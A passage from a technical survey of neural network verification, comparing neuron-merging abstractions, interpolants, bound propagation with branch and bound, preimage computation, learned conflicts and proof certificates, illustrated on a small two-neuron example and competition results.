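Abstraction slowed the easiest queries and helped most on the hard ones. With Planet, another complete verifier, it raised the number of CIFAR10 queries solved from 1 to 21 out of 48.

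Liu and colleagues also ran the 2019 tool on robustness queries for the aircraft networks. At the largest perturbation, their method solved 886 of 900 queries within an hour each, while the 2019 tool solved 327 or 233, depending on how it built its first abstraction. When the 2019 tool succeeded, its networks had between 684 and 887 hidden neurons on average, at least twice as many as the originals, while those from Liu and colleagues' method had between 210 and 271. Much of the 2019 tool's difficulty seems to come from quadrupling the network at the start.

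The two groups disagree on how far to merge before the first proof attempt. Elboher and colleagues found that merging everything possible was almost always faster than stopping as soon as a sample input produced an unsafe output. At all four perturbation sizes in the later tests, stopping early made the same tool faster on average and let it solve more queries. The best amount of initial merging probably depends on the safety margin.

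### Cutting connections in convolutional networks

In a convolutional network, each neuron reads only a small patch of the previous layer. Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, use this to simplify the network by cutting a neuron's incoming connections. They compute bounds on the neuron's value, then treat it as an extra input that can take any value within those bounds. They then remove earlier neurons that no longer lead to the output. After a spurious counterexample, the method restores some of the connections.

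Unlike freezing, this doesn't require the neuron to have a consistent effect on the output. But it gives no better result on the two-neuron network. If h2 can take any value from 0 to 1, y can still reach 2, because the abstraction has again lost the connection between h1 and h2.

With Marabou as the verifier, the method reduced the average running time by 15.7% and the median by 24.6%, and solved 13% more queries. Ostrovsky and colleagues expect little benefit for fully connected layers, where cutting off one neuron removes hardly any others because each earlier neuron also feeds the rest of the layer.

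### Merging by behaviour

Neurons with different weights may still behave alike on the inputs that matter. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) runs the network on a set of sample inputs and records every neuron's value for each input. It then uses k-means clustering to group neurons with similar lists of values. The neuron closest to the centre of each group stays, keeps its incoming weights, and takes over the outgoing weights of the others.

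They worked with digit classifiers and let accuracy fall by at most one percentage point. They could remove only 5.7% of the neurons from a network with six layers of 50 neurons, but 39.9% with six layers of 300 and 61.7% with six layers of 1,000. Adding layers without widening them made little difference. Wide networks apparently contain many neurons that do nearly the same thing.

Chau and colleagues extend the idea in a tool called LiNNA, which replaces a neuron with a weighted sum of several others. It can therefore remove a neuron that always has twice the value of another, which clustering would miss. LiNNA first selects the neurons to keep, called the *basis*. For every other neuron, it computes the weighted sum of basis neurons that comes closest to that neuron's values on the samples. It then multiplies the removed neuron's outgoing weights by each basis neuron's coefficient in the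 sum and adds the results to that basis neuron's outgoing weights.

Take the samples (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.4) in the two-neuron network. The first neuron's values are 0 and 0.2, and the second's are 0 and 0.4. On these samples h1 is exactly half of h2, so LiNNA can remove the first neuron and return

y = 1.5·h2.

This is correct for both samples but wrong elsewhere. The true output is 1 at both (1, 0) and (1, 1), but the smaller network returns 1.5 at the first and 0 at the second. Because its output can be too low as well as too high, the smaller network is not an over-approximation. Suppose the property to verify is that no input with x2 ≥ 0.9 produces an output of at least 0.8. In the smaller network, y is at most 0.15 for these inputs, so a verifier would report that the property holds, but the input (1, 1) violates it in the original network.

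### LiNNA's comparison of weights and behaviour

Chau and colleagues compared four methods, mainly by how accurately the smaller networks they produce classify new images. Only *bisimulation* compares weights. It merges neurons if their constants and each of their corresponding incoming weights differ by at most some δ. Prabhakar proposed it in 2022, and Chau and colleagues wrote the first implementation. The times below are medians for digit classifiers with three to seven layers of 100 neurons.

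| Method | Compares | Replaces a neuron with | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| bisimulation | weights | another neuron | 1–2 s |
| DeepAbstract | values on samples | another neuron | 187–2,419 s |
| LiNNA, fast version | values on samples | a weighted sum | 1.5–3 s |
| LiNNA, greedy version | values on samples | a weighted sum | 56–230 s |

The fast version of LiNNA keeps the neurons whose values vary most across the samples, while the greedy version tests the effect of every possible removal. On a digit classifier with three layers of 100 neurons, both versions were more accurate than DeepAbstract at every reduction in size, and DeepAbstract was more accurate than bisimulation. The greedy version was usually slightly more accurate than the fast one.

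LiNNA's advantage over bisimulation was largest on wide networks. In digit classifiers with four layers of at least 400 neurons, LiNNA could remove 80% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy, while bisimulation could remove 55%. On smaller networks for digits and for pictures of clothes, accuracy stayed fairly stable until about 60% of the neurons were removed. On CIFAR10, there was no such stable range. Chau and colleagues attribute this to the size and accuracy of those networks, which are harder to train.

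These results don't separate the effect of sampled values from that of weighted sums, because LiNNA uses both. To separate them, Chau and colleagues also ran LiNNA on weights alone. On a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, both methods that use values generally beat both methods that use weights. Weighted sums always helped when used with values, but with weights they helped only at large reductions, and bisimulation was more accurate at small ones.

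Comparing values therefore preserves accuracy better. However, comparing weights can give guarantees for every input, while values only describe behaviour on inputs similar to the samples. Measuring accuracy on new images favours comparing values because those images are typical inputs, but safety queries are often about atypical ones. Chau and colleagues did not connect LiNNA to a verifier, so their results don't show which approach leads to more proofs.

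LiNNA can also restore neurons when the smaller network labels an image differently from the original. On the same five-layer classifier, removing more neurons than intended and then restoring some gave higher accuracy than stopping at the intended size. This worked best when LiNNA restored the neurons whose weighted sums were furthest from their true values on the misclassified images. Trying every restoration fixed an image with a median of only one or two restored neurons, but the resulting networks were less accurate overall. It also took about four seconds per image, compared with less than one.

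### Getting a guarantee back from samples

A proof about a sample-based abstraction is harder to transfer to the original network than a counterexample is. One option is to use the smaller network instead of the original, so that the proof applies to the network in use. Ashok and colleagues report that the verifier DeepPoly, which quickly computes a range for every neuron, timed out after an hour on their network with six layers of 1,000 neurons but finished in under 21 minutes on the smaller version.

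To keep the original network, one needs a limit on how far the two outputs can differ. Let ε be the largest difference on the samples between a removed neuron and its weighted sum. For a ReLU network with L layers, counting the input and output layers, Chau and colleagues prove that the outputs differ on the samples by at most

b·(1 + a + a² + … + aᴸ⁻²), with a = ‖W‖ + η and b = ‖W‖·ε.

Here ‖W‖ is the largest norm of any layer's weight matrix, and η measures how much weight the replacements add. The bound grows exponentially with depth. With ‖W‖ = 3, η = 0, ε = 0.01 and six hidden layers, it is about 33, which is useless if the class scores differ by less. The bound for bisimulation grows even faster, because its base also includes the number of neurons in a layer.

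Actual errors are much smaller. Chau and colleagues divided each neuron's error on test images by its largest error on the training images. In a digit classifier with three layers of 100 neurons, the geometric mean of this ratio stayed below 0.3 in all but one case, even with 90% of the neurons removed. But the ratio exceeded 1 for some neurons and images, so the largest error on the training images does not bound the error on new ones.

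Ashok and colleagues transfer proofs by widening DeepPoly's ranges at every layer, according to the distance between each removed neuron and its representative. On a network with six layers of 300 neurons, DeepPoly alone proved robustness for 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. With 13.3% of the neurons removed, the whole procedure took 36 minutes and transferred proofs for 195 images. With 18.1% removed, it transferred proofs for only 63 images, and with 19.4% removed, for none, although DeepPoly could still prove the smaller network robust for 196. If accuracy were the only criterion, a network of the same size could lose 39.9% of its neurons, about twice the reduction at which proofs stopped transferring.

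They describe this procedure as sound, but they measure the distances on samples. In the two-neuron network, h1 and h2 differ by at most 0.2 on the two samples above, but by 1 at (1, 0). A transferred proof therefore relies on the assumption that no input in the query gives a larger distance than the samples did. A guarantee requires a limit that holds over the whole input set.

### Smaller networks for explanations

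*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses limits of this kind to speed up the search for abductive explanations, which takes at least one query per feature.

For each query, their method bounds each neuron's value over all inputs in the query. It removes neurons that behave alike on those inputs and adds their possible contributions to the next layer as an interval. In the two-neuron network, removing h2 leaves y between h1 and h1 + 1. The smaller network's output range always contains the original output, so if the predicted class scores highest even in the worst case, the proof also holds for the original network, without any assumption about samples.

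The search still frees one feature at a time. When the verifier can't confirm the class, the method runs the original network on the counterexample. If the class changes there too, the feature must stay fixed; otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the method restores some neurons and runs the verifier again. If the search finishes, it finds the same explanation as the standard procedure on the full network.

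| Dataset | Average time, full network | Average time, with abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

With a limit of 100 seconds per MNIST image, the explanations fixed 204 pixels on average, compared with 409 for the standard procedure. Keeping the network at a constant size worked less well, and the best such size, 50% of the neurons, gave 286 pixels. With 10% of the neurons the explanations fixed 507 pixels because the abstraction was too coarse, and with 90% they fixed 373 because each query took too long.

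Bassan and colleagues also tested Anchors, a popular method that checks its explanations only on samples. It took about half a second per MNIST image, but only 25% of its explanations on MNIST and 3% on CIFAR10 guaranteed the class.

### Smaller networks and interpolants

The methods keep different information about the two-neuron network, and only the interpolant proves that y stays below 1.2:

| Abstraction | Highest y it allows | Valid for |
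|---|---|---|
| merging by weights: 2·ReLU(x1 + x2) | 4 | all non-negative inputs |
| freezing h1: 1 + h2 | 2 | the input box |
| replacing h2 with its range: h1 + [0, 1] | 2 | the input box |
| replacing h1 with h2/2: 1.5·h2 | 1.5 | the two samples |
| interpolant: h1 + h2 ≤ 1 | 1 | the input box |

The example favours interpolation because the property depends on a relation between two neurons that have little in common. If the second neuron were an exact copy of the first, merging would remove it without loss. Merging exploits redundancy in the network, while interpolation exploits the fact that a property may depend on only a small part of what the network computes.

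An interpolant therefore depends more on the property. The merged network 2·ReLU(x1 + x2) depends on high outputs being unsafe, but not on the threshold or the input box. For example, if both inputs are at most 0.25, the same network proves y ≤ 1 without new merging. Freezing and interval methods also depend on the input set, because their bounds do. LiNNA's smaller network is the easiest to reuse because it depends on neither the property nor the input set, but its results need a separate guarantee.

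Interpolants are more useful than merging neurons when someone retrains the first layer, because the old proof about the second layer can still apply. A merged network would need new weights and a new proof.

Merging also takes less computation to set up, because it needs only comparisons and sums of weights, while an interpolant requires a solver to produce a proof or check guesses. The two approaches can be combined. Checking that a hidden layer satisfies a proposed interpolant is a safety query about the layers before it, so a verifier could answer it on a merged version of those layers.

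## Comparison with bound propagation and branch and bound

Interpolation needs a solver, either to refute a query or to check a guess. The fastest neural network verifiers refute the same kind of query without using interpolants or merging neurons. They first use bound propagation to compute a range for every neuron. If the ranges are too wide to settle the query, they use branch and bound, which splits the query into cases and computes new ranges for each.

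### Bounds on every neuron

Interval bounds take the least computation, but in the two-neuron network they allow y = 2, and the proof needs y < 1.2.

Linear bounds keep the inputs in the calculation. They use the triangle relaxation, the same triangles with which Dathathri and colleagues bounded each ReLU. Both weighted sums in the example lie between −1 and 1, so a sum z gives an output of at most (z + 1)/2:

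h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2
h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2.

Adding the two gives y ≤ x1 + 0.5, so y is at most 1.5. This is tighter than 2 because x2 cancels, which can't happen with separate ranges, but it is still above 1.2. The remaining slack comes from the triangles, which allow each neuron to output 0.75 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, where both actually output 0.5.

A neuron is *stable* if its range doesn't include both positive and negative values. Its phase is then certain, so it needs no triangle or case split. Tighter ranges make more neurons stable, which tightens the ranges in later layers.

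The bound of 1.5 comes from adding inequalities with non-negative multipliers, as in Farkas' lemma. This shows that the first layer implies h1 + h2 ≤ 1.5, which would be an interpolant if only outputs of 1.6 or more were unsafe. So a successful bound computation can contain an interpolant. Extracting it takes more care when there are ReLUs after the cut, because their triangle relaxations use input ranges that depend on the layers before the cut.

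The lower side of the triangle can be any line αz with α between 0 and 1, because all of these lines stay below the ReLU, but some give better bounds than others. If the last layer computes h1 − h2, the upper bound is (x1 + x2)/2 − α(x1 − x2). Every α up to 0.5 gives a maximum of 1, but α = 1 gives 1.5, which is worse than the interval bound.

The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts a network's weights. It can stop at any point and still have a valid bound, so it doesn't need to find the best slopes. Most of the computation is passes through the layers, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very quickly and for many subproblems at once. An SMT solver's simplex algorithm has to find multipliers that produce an exact contradiction, and is much harder to run in parallel.

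### Splitting on phases

When the bounds don't settle a query, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the query into two subproblems, one with the neuron on and one with it off. It computes new bounds for each and splits again where necessary. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes this search as the basis of most modern verifiers.

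Three leaves are enough for the two-neuron network:

1. With the first neuron off, y = h2, which is at most 1.
2. With both neurons on, y = 2·x1 − 1, which is at most 1.
3. With only the first neuron on, y = x1 + x2 − 1, which is at most 1.

The first leaf doesn't require a decision about the second neuron, so the search avoids one of the four on/off combinations. In a large network, a good early bound can remove very many combinations this way.

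The finished search tree is also a proof, and the rules for case splits turn it into an interpolant, which here is again h1 + h2 ≤ 1. A branch-and-bound verifier that stored its multipliers could therefore produce interpolants for some queries, although the fast tools are not built to do this.

The number of unstable neurons largely determines how long the search can take. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) points out that SMT solvers, integer programming and branch and bound all normally need one yes-or-no choice per unstable neuron. It shows that the last hidden layer needs only half as many choices when a verifier computes both a lower and an upper bound on the output. In the two-neuron network, for example, a linear program that minimises h1 + h2 sets h1 and h2 to their smallest allowed values, which are exactly the ReLU outputs, so only the upper bound needs splits.

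This saving isn't directly available at earlier layers, but a verifier can treat each layer in turn as the last one and pass the tighter ranges on. Xu and colleagues used this method to reduce verification time by up to 66.7% compared with β-CROWN, a predecessor of α,β-CROWN.

### The networks in the competitions

Since 2020, developers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each query. In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

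Thirteen tools took part the next year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Vibecheck, which two people at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. None of the thirteen tool descriptions mentions interpolation.

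| Networks | Weights and constants | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| aircraft networks | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Size is a poor measure of difficulty, since the largest network has the best possible score and one of the smallest has the worst. Some of the VGG-16 queries change only a single pixel, which probably leaves most neurons stable. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the transformer benchmark and had removed the queries that simple bounds could prove.

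Another entry, SuperSimple, shows how much the case splits contribute. This deliberately basic tool looks for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds once, without splitting. It proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, partly because it ran without a GPU and partly because some benchmarks exclude easy queries. But on the aircraft networks, whose queries were not filtered this way, it still proved only 54 of the 139 properties that hold.

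The networks in interpolation experiments are much smaller. Dathathri and colleagues ran timing tests on networks with up to 80 hidden neurons. In 2026, Kolárik and colleagues reached 14 layers of 50 neurons, or 700 ReLUs, and only some of their methods worked on layers of 200. The experiments also used different networks from those in the competitions, and there seems to be no published direct comparison.

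The aircraft networks are the closest thing to a shared benchmark for the two approaches. In 2019, an activation pattern that Gopinath and colleagues used like an interpolant cut the time for one proof on such a network from 31 minutes to seven. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 competition queries on these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The properties and machines differ, so these results don't directly compare the two methods, but they do show how much direct verification has improved since the first interpolation experiments.

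The comparison is less meaningful for explanations of a single input. Verifiers in the competition answer a yes-or-no question about a set of inputs, while Labbaf and colleagues already know the answer and only want a proof that generalises. They can produce useful proofs only for networks of up to a few hundred or a few thousand neurons, and a faster yes-or-no verifier wouldn't remove that limit.

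The gap in size is also smaller for controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on networks that control physical systems, with four tools and 12 benchmarks. A cruise controller has five layers of 20 neurons, and a steering controller has one layer of 500. These problems are hard because errors accumulate over time. The cruise controller acts every tenth of a second, and the property covers five seconds, or 50 decisions in a row. By comparison, Dathathri and colleagues proved their cart-pole property for one time step.

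Two of the four tools, CROWN-Reach and immrax, combine linear bounds for the network with a separate analysis of the physics. The cart-pole interpolants had a similar role. Interpolation can also find the sets of states needed for a proof over unlimited time, so control is a more promising area for it than large image classifiers.

### Preimages from linear bounds

Linear bounds can also describe which inputs lead to a given set of outputs (the set's preimage), the problem that Dathathri and colleagues solved with interpolants. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVPROP, an algorithm that computes how far the preimage can extend in a chosen direction in input space. Each direction gives one half-space that contains the whole preimage, and several together give a polytope.

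For the two-neuron network, let the output set be y ≥ 0.8 again and look for a lower limit on x1. The triangle relaxation gave y ≤ x1 + 0.5, so an output of at least 0.8 requires

x1 ≥ 0.3.

Interpolation from a single sample gave the same region. But the new limit also narrows the ranges of both neurons, since their sums can no longer fall below −0.7. This shrinks the triangles, and repeating the calculation gives x1 ≥ 0.48, then x1 ≥ 0.588. With more rounds the limit approaches 0.75, while the best possible value is 0.8. Splitting the box at x2 = 0.5 makes one of the neurons stable in each half, which removes the remaining slack, and further rounds then approach 0.8.

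With interpolation, the second sample moved the limit to 0.575. Another well-placed sample would move the limit further, but someone has to find it. INVPROP uses the output condition instead and needs neither samples nor a linear programming solver.

The same method speeds up ordinary safety queries. If the output is unsafe, meaning y ≥ 1.2, the first round gives x1 ≥ 0.7, the second gives x1 ≥ 0.98, and the third gives x1 ≥ 1.092, which is outside the box. No unsafe input therefore exists, and the proof needs no case split.

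Kotha and colleagues added this to α,β-CROWN and tested it on an object detector with 167,000 neurons. Of 116 harder queries, the original tool settled 48 within five minutes each, and the extended one settled six more. The gain is useful but much smaller than in the example, where two neurons cause all the difficulty.

For preimages themselves, they compared INVPROP with an earlier method on a small control system, working back ten time steps from an obstacle. The earlier method's region had about 4,000 times the volume of the true preimage, while INVPROP's had 1.46 times, and INVPROP took 18 seconds instead of 43. A second test used a network that should recognise inputs unlike its training data. Here the preimage has a shape that no convex region fits well:

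| Method | Volume compared with true preimage | Time |
|---|---|---|
| exact optimisation in each direction | 1.47 times | 1,562 s |
| INVPROP, one region | 4.39 times | 3.8 s |
| INVPROP, input space split into four | 1.14 times | 12 s |

Splitting the input space gave a better result than solving the convex problem exactly, and took less than a hundredth of the time.

PREMAP, the latest version of Zhang and colleagues' method, builds on this kind of splitting. It computes linear bounds on the output in terms of the inputs, and each bound turns directly into an inequality on the inputs. In the two-neuron network, for example, y ≤ x1 + 0.5 guarantees y < 0.8 wherever x1 < 0.3, so the region x1 < 0.3 is an under-approximation of the set of inputs with y < 0.8. A lower bound on y gives an over-approximation in the same way.

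The method then repeatedly splits the input region and computes new bounds for each part, so the result is a union of polytopes that don't overlap. PREMAP chooses its slopes to improve the volume of the region, which it estimates from random points, whereas a robustness verifier chooses them to improve the bound at the worst point. As with samples in interpolation, the random points affect how well the region fits but not whether the guarantee holds. Better choices of where to split have halved the time the 2023 version needed to reach the same precision.

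One of the test networks closely resembles the quadrant classifier of Dathathri and colleagues. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of 10 ReLUs and four outputs, and decides which of four parking spaces a point belongs to. Averages over the four outputs were:

| Method | Polytopes | Time | Share of true volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact preimage | 13 | 3,175 s | 100% |
| INVPROP, over-approximation | not given | 0.8 s | 106% |
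| PREMAP, over-approximation | 4 | 1.1 s | 108% |
| PREMAP, under-approximation | 4 | 1.1 s | 95% |

Dathathri and colleagues needed five polytopes for an over-approximation and two for an under-approximation on their own classifier. The shapes are therefore about equally simple. The researchers gave no volumes, so we can't compare precision directly.

On cart-pole, the two approaches produce quite different regions. The interpolants took up to five minutes to compute and had two half-spaces each, few enough for a person to read. For a cart-pole network with two layers of 64 neurons, PREMAP took 13 to 31 seconds and produced under-approximations of 25 to 66 polytopes, depending on the range of angular speeds. These covered 75% of the preimage, the target that Zhang and colleagues had set. The networks and input ranges were not the same, but the difference in shape follows from the methods.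 Interpolation is designed to use as few half-spaces as possible, whatever the resulting precision, while PREMAP keeps splitting until it reaches a chosen precision, which can take many polytopes.

Finding what share of inputs is safe requires precise volumes, and an interpolant gives no control over them. But two inequalities are more practical than 66 polytopes for a readable control rule or a fast run-time monitor.

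Both approaches have trouble with many inputs. In high dimension, INVPROP is mostly limited to boxes, since a box needs only two directions per input. Refining every layer also takes time quadratic in the depth. PREMAP can split on neurons instead of inputs, but a more precise approximation still needs more polytopes. For a controller with two layers of 256 neurons, it needed up to 677 polytopes and almost ten minutes to cover 75% of the preimage.

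Computing preimages exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) instead use random decision trees to propose regions, with statistical guarantees about how pure the regions are and how much they cover. These regions can't replace interpolants in a proof, because a small part of a region may violate the property.

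### Cutting the input space at an angle

INVPROP and many verifiers for networks with few inputs split one input at a time, so every cut is parallel to an axis. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) gives an example where such splits never succeed. The network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x), which is the larger of x and y when both lie between 0 and 1. The true maximum is therefore 1, but interval bounds give 2 and linear bounds give 1.5. However many times a verifier halves the range of x, some box near x = 1 still contains points on both sides of the line y = x, so the second neuron stays unstable there and the bound stays above 1.

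The same difficulty arises with the two-neuron network if every output above 1 is unsafe. Any box that contains the corner (1, 1) and has some width in both directions crosses the line x1 = x2, and the linear bound on the output over that box is slightly above 1. A cut along that line removes the difficulty, because the second neuron is active everywhere on one side and inactive everywhere on the other.

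The tool DCut takes the direction of each cut from the linear bounds on an unstable neuron. It rotates the coordinates so that the cut is parallel to one of the new axes, computes bounds there, then recomputes them in the original coordinates with the neuron's phase known. The second calculation matters because a box in the rotated coordinates can contain points outside the original box. In the example, the first calculation still gives a bound of 1.5, and the second gives 1.

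For a neuron in a later layer, the border between on and off may be bent. DCut then uses a lower and an upper linear bound to create up to three subproblems, in which the neuron is certainly on, certainly off, or undecided. DCut doesn't always finish, because the undecided subproblem may remain.

In 93.5% of cases on the aircraft networks, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal, a 2018 tool that makes axis-parallel cuts. In one case, DCut proved 64 subproblems and ReluVal proved 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.6% of cases, because it solves linear programs for every cut. Hjort and Rezine did not compare DCut with the current competition winners, which use GPUs and better bounds.

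Like interpolants, these cuts can relate several inputs in a single inequality, but they serve a different purpose. A cut only divides the search, since the verifier still has to prove the property on both sides of the hyperplane. An interpolant summarises one part of the problem, and the rest of the proof can use the summary in place of that part.

The cutting planes in α,β-CROWN are closer to interpolants. They are extra inequalities that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but the relaxation violates. In the two-neuron network, h1 + h2 ≤ 1 would be one, and adding it to the triangle relaxations would settle the query without a split. Unlike an interpolant, however, a cutting plane may involve neurons from any layers and doesn't have to prove anything by itself.

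### Learned conflicts and interpolants

Verifiers can also reuse facts from one query in later ones. When branch and bound rules out a subproblem, the phases that define it form a conflict, meaning that no input with those phases violates the property. NeuralSAT uses conflicts within a single query, much as SAT solvers do, while Elsaleh and colleagues keep them for later queries on the same network.

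For the two-neuron network, the query with unsafe outputs y ≥ 0.8 has violations. Suppose the search examines the case with both neurons off before it finds a violation. The output there is 0, so the verifier records "both off" as a conflict. If the user then asks about a smaller box with x1 ≤ 0.7, the conflict still applies. As soon as the search turns the first neuron off, a SAT solver concludes that the second must be on, without another split.

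Elsaleh and colleagues prove that reusing conflicts from an earlier query is sound if the new query's input set and unsafe set both lie within the earlier ones. If the earlier query was safe, the new one is too, so reuse helps only when the earlier query ended with a violation or didn't finish. This happens often in a search for the largest safe perturbation, where conflicts from a failed attempt with a large perturbation carry over to every smaller one.

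Adding the technique to the verifier Marabou made verification up to 1.9 times as fast in tests on this search, queries with repeated input splitting, and abductive explanations.

Like an interpolant, a conflict comes from a refutation, leaves out details the refutation didn't use, and can shorten a later proof. But a conflict usually follows from A and B together. "Both off" is impossible only because the outputs in question are at least 0.8, and neither the first layer nor the unsafe set rules it out alone. An interpolant follows from A alone and contradicts B alone, so each half of the proof remains valid when the other half changes.

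This matters when the input set grows. Suppose the unsafe outputs are y ≥ 1.2 again and the range of x1 expands to [−1, 1]. The theorem no longer allows a verifier to reuse any conflict from the old query, because the new input set isn't contained in the old one. With the interpolant h1 + h2 ≤ 1, the proof about the last layer remains valid, and the verifier only has to check that the first layer still satisfies the inequality, which it does. The proof about the last layer also remains valid if the first layer is retrained, whereas reusing conflicts requires an unchanged network.

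A conflict is only a list of neuron phases, and the verifier gets it as a by-product of work it already does. Unlike an interpolant, it can cover neurons in any layer without a decision about where to cut the network. Each conflict excludes only some phase combinations, so a search may collect many conflicts, but SAT solvers handle large sets of such clauses efficiently. A good interpolant, if one can be found, can exclude all the same combinations with a single inequality.

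## What the guarantees cover and how they are checked

A valid interpolant between two layers proves the following:

*For every real-valued input in the stated set, the encoded network, in exact arithmetic, gives a safe output.*

For a space explanation, the stated set is the region that the interpolant itself describes, within the permitted range of each feature. The guarantee has no exceptions, but its value in practice depends on four conditions:

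- The formula describes the network that people actually use.
- The solver made no mistake, or someone has checked its result.
- Rounding in the deployed network is too small to matter.
- The property captures what its users care about.

The first condition can fail in ordinary ways. Engineers usually train a network in one program, export it to an exchange format and load that file into a verifier. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how these steps can change the network. An exporter that records a single run can miss a branch that the run didn't take, and two programs can pad the edges of an image differently. Preprocessing can also take inputs outside the range that a proof covers. The proof for the two-neuron network assumes inputs between 0 and 1. If the deployed program scales them to run from 0 to 2, the output can reach 3, and the proof is still correct but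 covers only some of the inputs.

George and colleagues define the network once in Lean, a language for both programming and proving theorems, and use that definition to run the network and to verify it. The proofs do not cover the fast routines for graphics processors.

### Checking an interpolant from scratch

The two queries that check a guessed interpolant, A with "not I" and I with B, can check any interpolant, even one from a faulty solver. A different solver can run them. For h1 + h2 ≤ 1 in the two-neuron network, the first query involves four on/off combinations of the neurons and the second involves none.

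How much computation the checks take depends on the form of the interpolant I. If I joins k inequalities with "and", the first check splits into k separate queries, one for each inequality that a point of A might violate. If I joins them with "or", the second check splits instead.

The position of the cut matters more. If the cut is in the middle of the network, each query contains only part of the network. When the cut is at a single input, the first check only requires substituting the input's values into I, but the second is a query about the whole network over a whole region. Reduce timed out on this kind of query for every useful variant on the digit network of Labbaf and colleagues. For explanations that use such a cut, checking the solver's original proof is more practical.

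Testing on samples takes far less computation but gives weaker assurance. If outputs of 0.999 or more were unsafe in the two-neuron network, about one input in 2,000 would violate the property, and a thousand random tests would find no violation about 61% of the time. In general, N random tests without a violation show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in N inputs are unsafe. That may be enough if inputs arrive at random, but not if somebody is searching for unsafe inputs. One advantage of testing is that it runs the deployed program, including its preprocessing and rounding.

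### Certificates

A solver's answer is more trustworthy if it comes with a certificate, a record that a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced certificates of safety for the verifier Marabou. Each certificate consists of the search tree and a list of Farkas multipliers for each leaf.

Marabou's encoding keeps these lists short. For each neuron, it adds a variable a for the difference between the neuron's output and its weighted sum. Turning the neuron on sets a to 0, and turning it off sets the output to 0. Case splits therefore change only the bounds on variables, not the equations, so a leaf needs just one multiplier per equation. The checker adds up the multiplied equations, which gives an expression that must equal 0. It then computes the largest value the bounds allow for this expression. If that value is negative, the leaf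 has no solution.

For the two-neuron network with y ≥ 1.2 unsafe, three leaves suffice:

| Leaf | Expression that must equal 0 | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| first neuron off | h1 + h2 − y | 0 + 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 |
| both on | 2·x1 − 1 + a1 + a2 − y | 2 − 1 + 0 + 0 − 1.2 = −0.2 |
| only the first on | x1 + x2 − 1 + a1 + h2 − y | 1 + 1 − 1 + 0 + 0 − 1.2 = −0.2 |

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that checking a leaf takes time proportional to the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions. However, the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates for both the leaves and each bound that a verifier derives. The solver doesn't have to be reliable in either scheme, because a checker tests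 the multipliers using exact fractions.

The same technique applies to interpolants. Each of the two checks can produce a certificate, and if somebody retrains the first layer, only the certificate for A and "not I" needs replacing.

### A checker with a correctness proof

Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers and has no correctness proof. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents a replacement written in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. Its correctness proof therefore covers the program that runs, which computes with exact numbers.

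The checker works through the tree from the top. At each split, it confirms that the split refers to a ReLU in the query, computes the new bounds for both branches, and checks each branch in turn. At each leaf, it tests the multipliers. If a test fails, the checker can report which part of the tree failed.

The soundness theorem states that if the checker accepts a tree, the encoded query has no solution. The proof is by induction on the tree. At a leaf, the proof uses only the easy direction of Farkas' lemma, that valid multipliers rule out a solution. At a split, it shows that any solution of the parent query satisfies the bounds of at least one branch. An error in Marabou can therefore cause the checker to reject a certificate, but not to accept one for a query that has a solution.

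The theorem starts from the encoded query, which already includes the bounds that Marabou computed for the hidden neurons. A mistake in translating the network into this query would go unnoticed. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend the proof back to the original specification.

They tested the checker on certificates smaller than 5 MB. The times are averages per query.

| Task | ReLUs | Certificates | Verification | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
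|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vehicle collisions | 137 | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every certificate. Checking with Imandra took almost five times as long as finding the proof, and hundreds or thousands of times as long as checking with the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute this mainly to exact arithmetic and to storing vectors as lists, which are convenient for proofs but slow. Better data structures could make the Imandra checker somewhat faster.

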